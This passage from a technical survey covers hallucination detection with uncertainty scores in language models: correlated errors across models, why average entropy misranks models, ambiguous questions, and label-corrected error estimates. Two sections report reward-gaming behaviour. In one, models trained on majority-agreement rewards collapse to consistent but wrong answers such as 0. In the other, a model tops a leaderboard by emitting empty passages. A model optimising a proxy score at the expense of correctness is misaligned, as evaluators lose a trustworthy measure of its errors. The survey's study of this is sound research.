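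Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement between two models, because most models tend to pick some of the same wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares two models' agreement with how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. This comparison is useful for explaining why models share errors, but the cause doesn't matter for detection, since a second model that repeats an error cannot expose it by disagreeing.

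Newer models share errors too. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. Each pair had only 12 to 15 joint errors, and the difference was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. All four models missed the same six questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

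A simple detector shows how much overlap matters. Suppose it flags an answer whenever a second model gives a different one. Let $r$ be the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats, and $c$ the share of its correct answers that the second also gives. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(1 - r) + c}{2}$$

With $c = 0.9$, AUROC is 0.90 if the second model repeats 10% of the errors and 0.65 if it repeats 60%. A weak second model can also make the detector worse by causing false alarms. If the second model repeats 10% of the errors but agrees with half of the correct answers, AUROC is 0.70.

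Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Checking the best model against the majority would have flagged many of its correct answers.

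### When the second model knows more

If the second model is much stronger, a cross-model score may mainly reflect its ability to answer the question. In Tan and colleagues' test with Qwen2.5 72B, $\lambda$ was 1, so the score used none of the first model's hidden states. The 72-billion-parameter model was judging a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, so the result does not measure the smaller model's uncertainty. The score is still useful for catching errors, but a fair test would also compare the smaller model's answer with the larger model's own answer to the question.

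The comparison between similar-sized models is less open to this objection because none is much more capable than the others, though five models together can still contain more knowledge than one. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that when they compared Mistral 7B with a single other model on TriviaQA, a larger and more capable model produced a larger gain. Comparison with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also improved detection for the much larger Qwen2.5 32B.

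The amount of computation depends mainly on whether the second model has to write anything. Tan and colleagues' verifier reads each answer once, whereas they estimate that earlier methods of comparing models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. The observers in *Grounding Probes* took 60 milliseconds per response with 3 billion parameters and 198 milliseconds with 14 billion. A 70-billion-parameter verifier also needs far more memory than the 7-billion-parameter model it checks. Both kinds of probe need labelled training data.

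Comparing written answers doesn't require labels or hidden states, so it also works with commercial models. On SimpleQA, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Hamidieh and colleagues' timing test, ten samples from one model took 244 seconds on a single graphics processor. Two samples from each of five models took 392 seconds on one processor, which had to load each model in turn, and about 78 seconds on five processors running in parallel. Keyword perturbation needs many passes through the original model for each question, but using attention or gradients to choose which keywords to test reduced the number of passes and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

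## Rating whole models by their uncertainty scores

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks one model's answers by hallucination risk, not whether a model with a lower average uncertainty score hallucinates less. A detector can rank every model's answers well and still rank the models in the wrong order.

### Fewer errors, worse average

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with ten samples per question. When either model is right, all ten samples give the same answer. Model 1's samples are also identical when it is wrong, while Model 2's wrong samples split evenly between two answers.

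| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy of each wrong answer | 0 | 0.69 |
| Average semantic entropy over 100 questions | 0 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model 1 looks flawless when rated by average entropy, and Model 2 looks worse even though it makes half as many errors. This happens because the detector cannot find Model 1's errors.

If $e$ is a model's error rate, and $m_w$ and $m_r$ are the mean scores of its wrong and right answers, then

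$$\text{average score} = m_r + e\,(m_w - m_r)$$

The average score tracks the error rate across models only if $m_r$ and $m_w$ are about the same for every model. A high AUROC does not ensure this. If one model's 20 errors all score 0.3, another's 10 errors all score 0.9, and every correct answer scores 0, the detector has an AUROC of 1 on both models. The averages over 100 answers are 0.06 and 0.09, so the model with more errors still looks better. Computing AUROC on the pooled answers of several models does not solve the problem either. The pooled AUROC for Models 1 and 2 is 0.67, well above chance, but the averages rank the two models in the wrong order.

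Model 1 is an extreme case, but real models partly resemble it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, over 68% of the confident errors made by instruction-tuned models persisted through ten new samples. Among answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. The gap between $m_w$ and $m_r$ also seems to vary. Agnimo and colleagues found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination was often weak and its strength depended on the model as well as the task.

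*Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty methods are a form of clustering, which measures how consistent a model's outputs are and not whether they are correct. Consistency often helps separate one model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the criticism goes too far when the methods are used for sorting answers. But it fully applies when average scores are used to rate whole models, because a given level of consistency doesn't correspond to a given error rate.

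### Questions with more than one right answer

Averaging can also penalise a model for uncertainty unrelated to error. Suppose a user asks a model to name one princess in the film *Frozen*. A model that answers Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33% of the time is always right, but its semantic entropy is 0.63, almost as high as for Model 2's errors. A model that always answers Elsa scores 0. Differences in detail have the same effect. A model that gives a launch date as a year in half its samples and as a full date in the other half can score 0.69 without making a mistake.

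Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Let $p^*(c)$ be the true distribution over answers and $p(c)$ the model's distribution. Then

$$-\sum_c p^*(c)\log p(c) = \underbrace{-\sum_c p^*(c)\log p^*(c)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_c p^*(c)\log\frac{p^*(c)}{p(c)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is the spread of the true answers, which no amount of knowledge would remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the distance between the model's distribution and the true one, which better training could reduce. Hamidieh and colleagues instead used "aleatoric" for disagreement within one model and "epistemic" for the excess disagreement between models.

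If a question has a single right answer, aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and epistemic uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. In case C, where the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, epistemic uncertainty is 0.51. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for such questions, high entropy guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. For example, with three possible answers and an entropy of 0.90, no answer can have a probability above about 0.64, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.44.

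Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because the model may give a wrong answer a high probability. Tomov and colleagues can show that this is rare only by assuming that the model's epistemic uncertainty is low on average. That may be reasonable for a well-trained model on familiar questions, but an evaluator cannot assume it when rating models, because a low average means that the model tends to give the right answers high probabilities, which is close to what the rating should establish.

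When a question can have several right answers, even high entropy no longer guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For any distribution of a model's answers over $K$ possibilities, the true distribution could be identical, which would make epistemic uncertainty zero. Or the only right answer could be the one the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so epistemic uncertainty would be at least $\log K$. No function of the model's distribution can distinguish these two cases.

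To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and questions with several correct answers from *MAQA* (2024). They estimated how common each answer is by counting how often it appears in English Wikipedia together with the subject of the question. For the components of the "fire triangle", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The resulting sets contain 2,553 and 468 questions.

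The table shows how often a detector gave the higher score to the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, except in the last row, which covers two ensembles of three models each.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
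| Non-linear probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All three detectors fell close to chance on the MAQA questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores were higher, rather than lower, when the model was closer to the true distribution.

These results do not measure how well the detectors find false answers. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time never makes a mistake, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 0.9 because it names Anna too rarely. The true distributions are also only as meaningful as the Wikipedia counts, although counts from another large text collection were similar. *MAQA* itself reports ordinary AUROCs, which also fell when questions had several correct answers. They fell much less on questions from AmbigQA, most of which still call for a single answer.

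Ambiguous questions can raise or lower a model's uncertainty scores. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), when a question had several correct answers, Gemma 3 12B's correct responses had higher uncertainty scores and were harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When a question left out necessary information, the model tended to answer confidently based on one interpretation, so its scores stayed below those of wrong answers. A test set with both kinds of question could therefore raise or lower a model's average score, depending on how readily the model answers based on one interpretation.

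An obvious remedy is to estimate how ambiguous each question is and adjust the scores for it. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, though the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not. Estimating ambiguity from a model's own answers is less reliable. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that such an estimate should stay the same when a different model answers the same question, but it changed. On AmbigQA, smaller models were worse at recognising ambiguous questions than larger ones from the same family, by up to 4.2 percentage points of AUROC for Claude 4.5. Estimates based on possible clarifications of the question, without any answers, were often the most accurate. An evaluator would do better to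 estimate ambiguity once per question than to estimate it separately from each model's answers.

### A leaderboard that rewarded empty answers

Hugging Face's blog post *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* describes a public ranking of open models that used SelfCheckGPT in one of its tests. Each model wrote six Wikipedia-style passages for each of 238 openings, one at temperature 0 and five at temperature 1. A natural language inference model checked every sentence of the temperature 0 passage against the other five passages. If any sentence was very likely to be inconsistent with them, the whole passage counted as a hallucination.

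The best-scoring model in the early results was a version of Mistral 7B called OpenOrca. Hugging Face attributes this partly to the model always producing empty passages, which are trivially consistent with each other. A Mixtral model whose passages were very similar to each other also scored well.

Excluding empty passages would fix only the most visible part of the problem. One inconsistent sentence is enough for a passage to fail, so short passages have an advantage, as short responses do on RAGTruth. Manakul and colleagues originally tested SelfCheckGPT by ranking sentences and passages that all came from GPT-3, so their results gave no reason to expect it to compare different models fairly. Models also differ in how much their output varies at temperature 1, regardless of what they know.

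Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) describe the same project in a paper also called *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*. They list self-consistency as a type of task, but the 15 tasks they use to compare 20 models do not include SelfCheckGPT. They give each model a factuality score and a faithfulness score, which average its results on tasks with reference answers, labels or explicit rules. An empty answer scores low on most of these tasks.

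### Other metrics on 37 models

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of hallucination metrics on 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. None of the metrics uses the model's own uncertainty. They rely on word overlap, similarity of meaning, the verdicts of trained evaluators and judges, or whether questions about a response have the same answers in a source text. The sixth set combines several of the others. One metric is called "consistency", but it is a trained evaluator that checks whether a response agrees factually with another text and does not compare repeated samples.

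The study is still relevant because most of these metrics did poorly even though they had a source or reference answer to compare with, which uncertainty scores lack. On five sets of labelled responses, a GPT-4 judge had an average F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for random labels. The consistency evaluator had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.50, which Kulkarni and colleagues give as the level of random scores. On two of the sets, the consistency evaluator and one similarity metric classified every response as a hallucination. They still matched many of the labels because most responses in those sets were hallucinated. A metric that does this would give every model the same rating.

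The labelled responses came from existing datasets, not from the 37 models, so the study does not directly test whether any metric ranks those models as people would. It does show that the metrics give conflicting ratings of the models. Google's Gemma models, for example, often declined to answer, so they scored low on similarity to the reference text but were rated well by the judge. Average semantic entropy would also rate a model well if it declined in every sample, but would rate it poorly if it declined in only half of them.

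Kulkarni and colleagues also report that only the judge's scores changed significantly with model size on both datasets used for this test. But four other metrics in their own results had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 on both datasets, which contradicts this claim. However, several metrics showed no steady trend with size, and some changed in opposite directions.

### When low entropy becomes the goal

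A rating creates an incentive to improve the score, and semantic entropy is easy to reduce by training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, do this deliberately to improve reasoning without correct answers. Their method, EMPO, samples several answers to a question, clusters them by meaning, and rewards each answer with its cluster's share $r$ of the samples. It then compares each reward with the average for that question:

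$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. In case C, the advantage is +0.78 for Canberra, −0.89 for Sydney and −2.00 for Melbourne, so the model becomes more likely to answer Canberra. If six of the samples had been Sydney and three Canberra, the same calculation would have made it more likely to answer Sydney. In case B, all ten rewards are equal, so training on the question doesn't correct the model's error.

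The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 30.7% to 48.1%. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the model choosing good lines of reasoning more consistently, not to new skills.

An invented example shows how a model's accuracy can rise while uncertainty scores stop revealing its errors. On 70 of 100 questions, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.1. On the other 30, it gives a wrong answer 0.5, the right answer 0.4 and another wrong answer 0.1. Training then raises the probability of the most likely answer to 1 on every question.

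| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers that are right | 54% | 70% |
| Greedy answers that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Entropy when the greedy answer is right | 0.90 | 0 |
| Entropy when the greedy answer is wrong | 0.94 | 0 |

Before training, all 30 wrong greedy answers would have higher exact entropy than the right ones. After training, the same 30 answers are still wrong, but entropy separates them from the right ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5), and the average entropy is the same as a perfect model's.

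*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a closely related reward leads to this end state. If training rewards only agreement with the majority, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger and train only on questions with moderate entropy. This filter excludes hopeless questions and those already settled, but it cannot separate the two groups in the example because their entropies are almost the same.

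Experiments with majority rewards have produced worse failures than the one in the example. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models at first improved about as much as they did with correct answers, then began to optimise consistency at the expense of correctness. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), which tracked Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, agreement between the model's samples rose much faster under majority rewards than under training with the true answers, but without a matching rise in accuracy. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answer improved briefly and then fell almost to zero.

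*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides the clearest case. After 846 training steps on science questions, a small Qwen model worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Every sample agreed, so both answers received the full reward and would have had zero semantic entropy.

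Such collapses are not inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that researchers have not settled when training without labels works, and looks for conditions under which majority rewards can replace checked answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, lists several safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. A developer can therefore use agreement as a reward, with care, but it is then no longer independent evidence that the training worked.

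### Training for more varied errors

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, train models in the opposite direction, toward more varied output. They had noticed that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical responses for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. They hoped that, after training, a model's responses would still agree in meaning when it could answer correctly and would differ in meaning when it could not.

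One version of the training gives the model several differently worded correct answers to each question. Another uses pairs of responses in which a list of varied answers is preferred to a list of near-copies. A third applies both in turn. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, averaged over three models and three sets of questions, and accuracy on TriviaQA, averaged over the three models.

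| Training | AUROC | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 65% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one answer per question | 0.74 | 55% |
| Varied correct answers | 0.75 | 58% |
| Preference pairs | 0.75 | 66% |
| Both | 0.76 | 58% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the largest gain in AUROC, so variety explains only part of it. Some of the gain may also come from a change in the errors. Several of the trained models got more TriviaQA questions wrong, and new errors on questions a model used to answer correctly could be unusually easy to detect. Training on preference pairs is the most convincing version because it improved detection without lowering accuracy. Li, Dai and Li also report that entropy from a fine-tuned copy can predict errors in the original model's answers, so a developer could leave the original unchanged and use the copy only as a detector.

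Training on varied answers raised semantic entropy overall, and most for hallucinations. With the threshold set to flag 20% of correct answers, the detector missed 33.7% of the hallucinations on NQ-Open before this training and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD, it missed 30.3% before and 22.4% after. Accuracy on these two sets changed by less than three percentage points for every model. A leaderboard that ranked models by average entropy would have ranked the fine-tuned model lower after this training, even though the detector now caught a larger share of its hallucinations.

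### Correcting the average with labelled answers

An evaluator can make the average meaningful by labelling a small random sample of each model's answers. The labels show how far the detector's scores are from the truth, and the evaluator applies that correction to the average over all the answers. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. With scores $s_i$ for $N$ unlabelled answers, and $n$ labelled ones for which $y_j$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, the estimated error rate is

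$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \lambda s_j)$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how much weight the scores get. The estimate is correct on average over random samples, even if the detector is poor, because the second term cancels the detector's bias in the first.

Suppose Models 1 and 2 answer 10,000 questions with the same error patterns as before, and the evaluator labels 200 more answers from each. For simplicity, assume that exactly 20% of Model 1's answers in these samples and 10% of Model 2's are wrong, and set $\lambda$ to 1.

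| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0.069 |
| Correction | +0.200 | +0.031 |
| Estimated error rate | 20% | 10% |
| Standard error with the scores | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Standard error from the labels alone | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |

The models are now in the right order. The scores make the estimate for Model 2 three times as precise. They make the estimate for Model 1 neither better nor worse, because they cannot detect that model's errors.

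Most real detectors would help less than this. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and plenty of unlabelled answers, the scores reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and error. In the earlier example of 200 questions, where flagging disagreement caught 60 of 70 errors and had an AUROC of 0.77, $\rho$ is 0.52. The evaluator would still need about 145 of the 200 labels, though saving about 55 is worthwhile when experts charge by the hour.

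The correction is valid only if the labelled answers come from a random sample of the questions the rating covers. An evaluator who labels mainly the easy answers, or the ones the detector flagged, has to reweight them. The model, prompt, temperature and detector must also be the same for labelled and unlabelled answers. One model's correction is not valid for another. For example, adding Model 2's correction to Model 1's average would give an error rate of 3% instead of 20%.

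The labels have to be right, because the method removes the detector's bias but not the labeller's. If an LLM judge rejects correct answers for being long, the estimate converges on the error rate implied by the judge's labels, not the true one. The evaluator must also keep the labelled sample separate from any answers used to train the detector. A probe that has partly memorised those labels would be more accurate on them than on other answers, which would make the correction too small.

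Measuring rare errors requires larger samples. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no errors. When that happens, the two terms that involve the scores roughly cancel, and the estimated error rate is close to zero however well the detector works.
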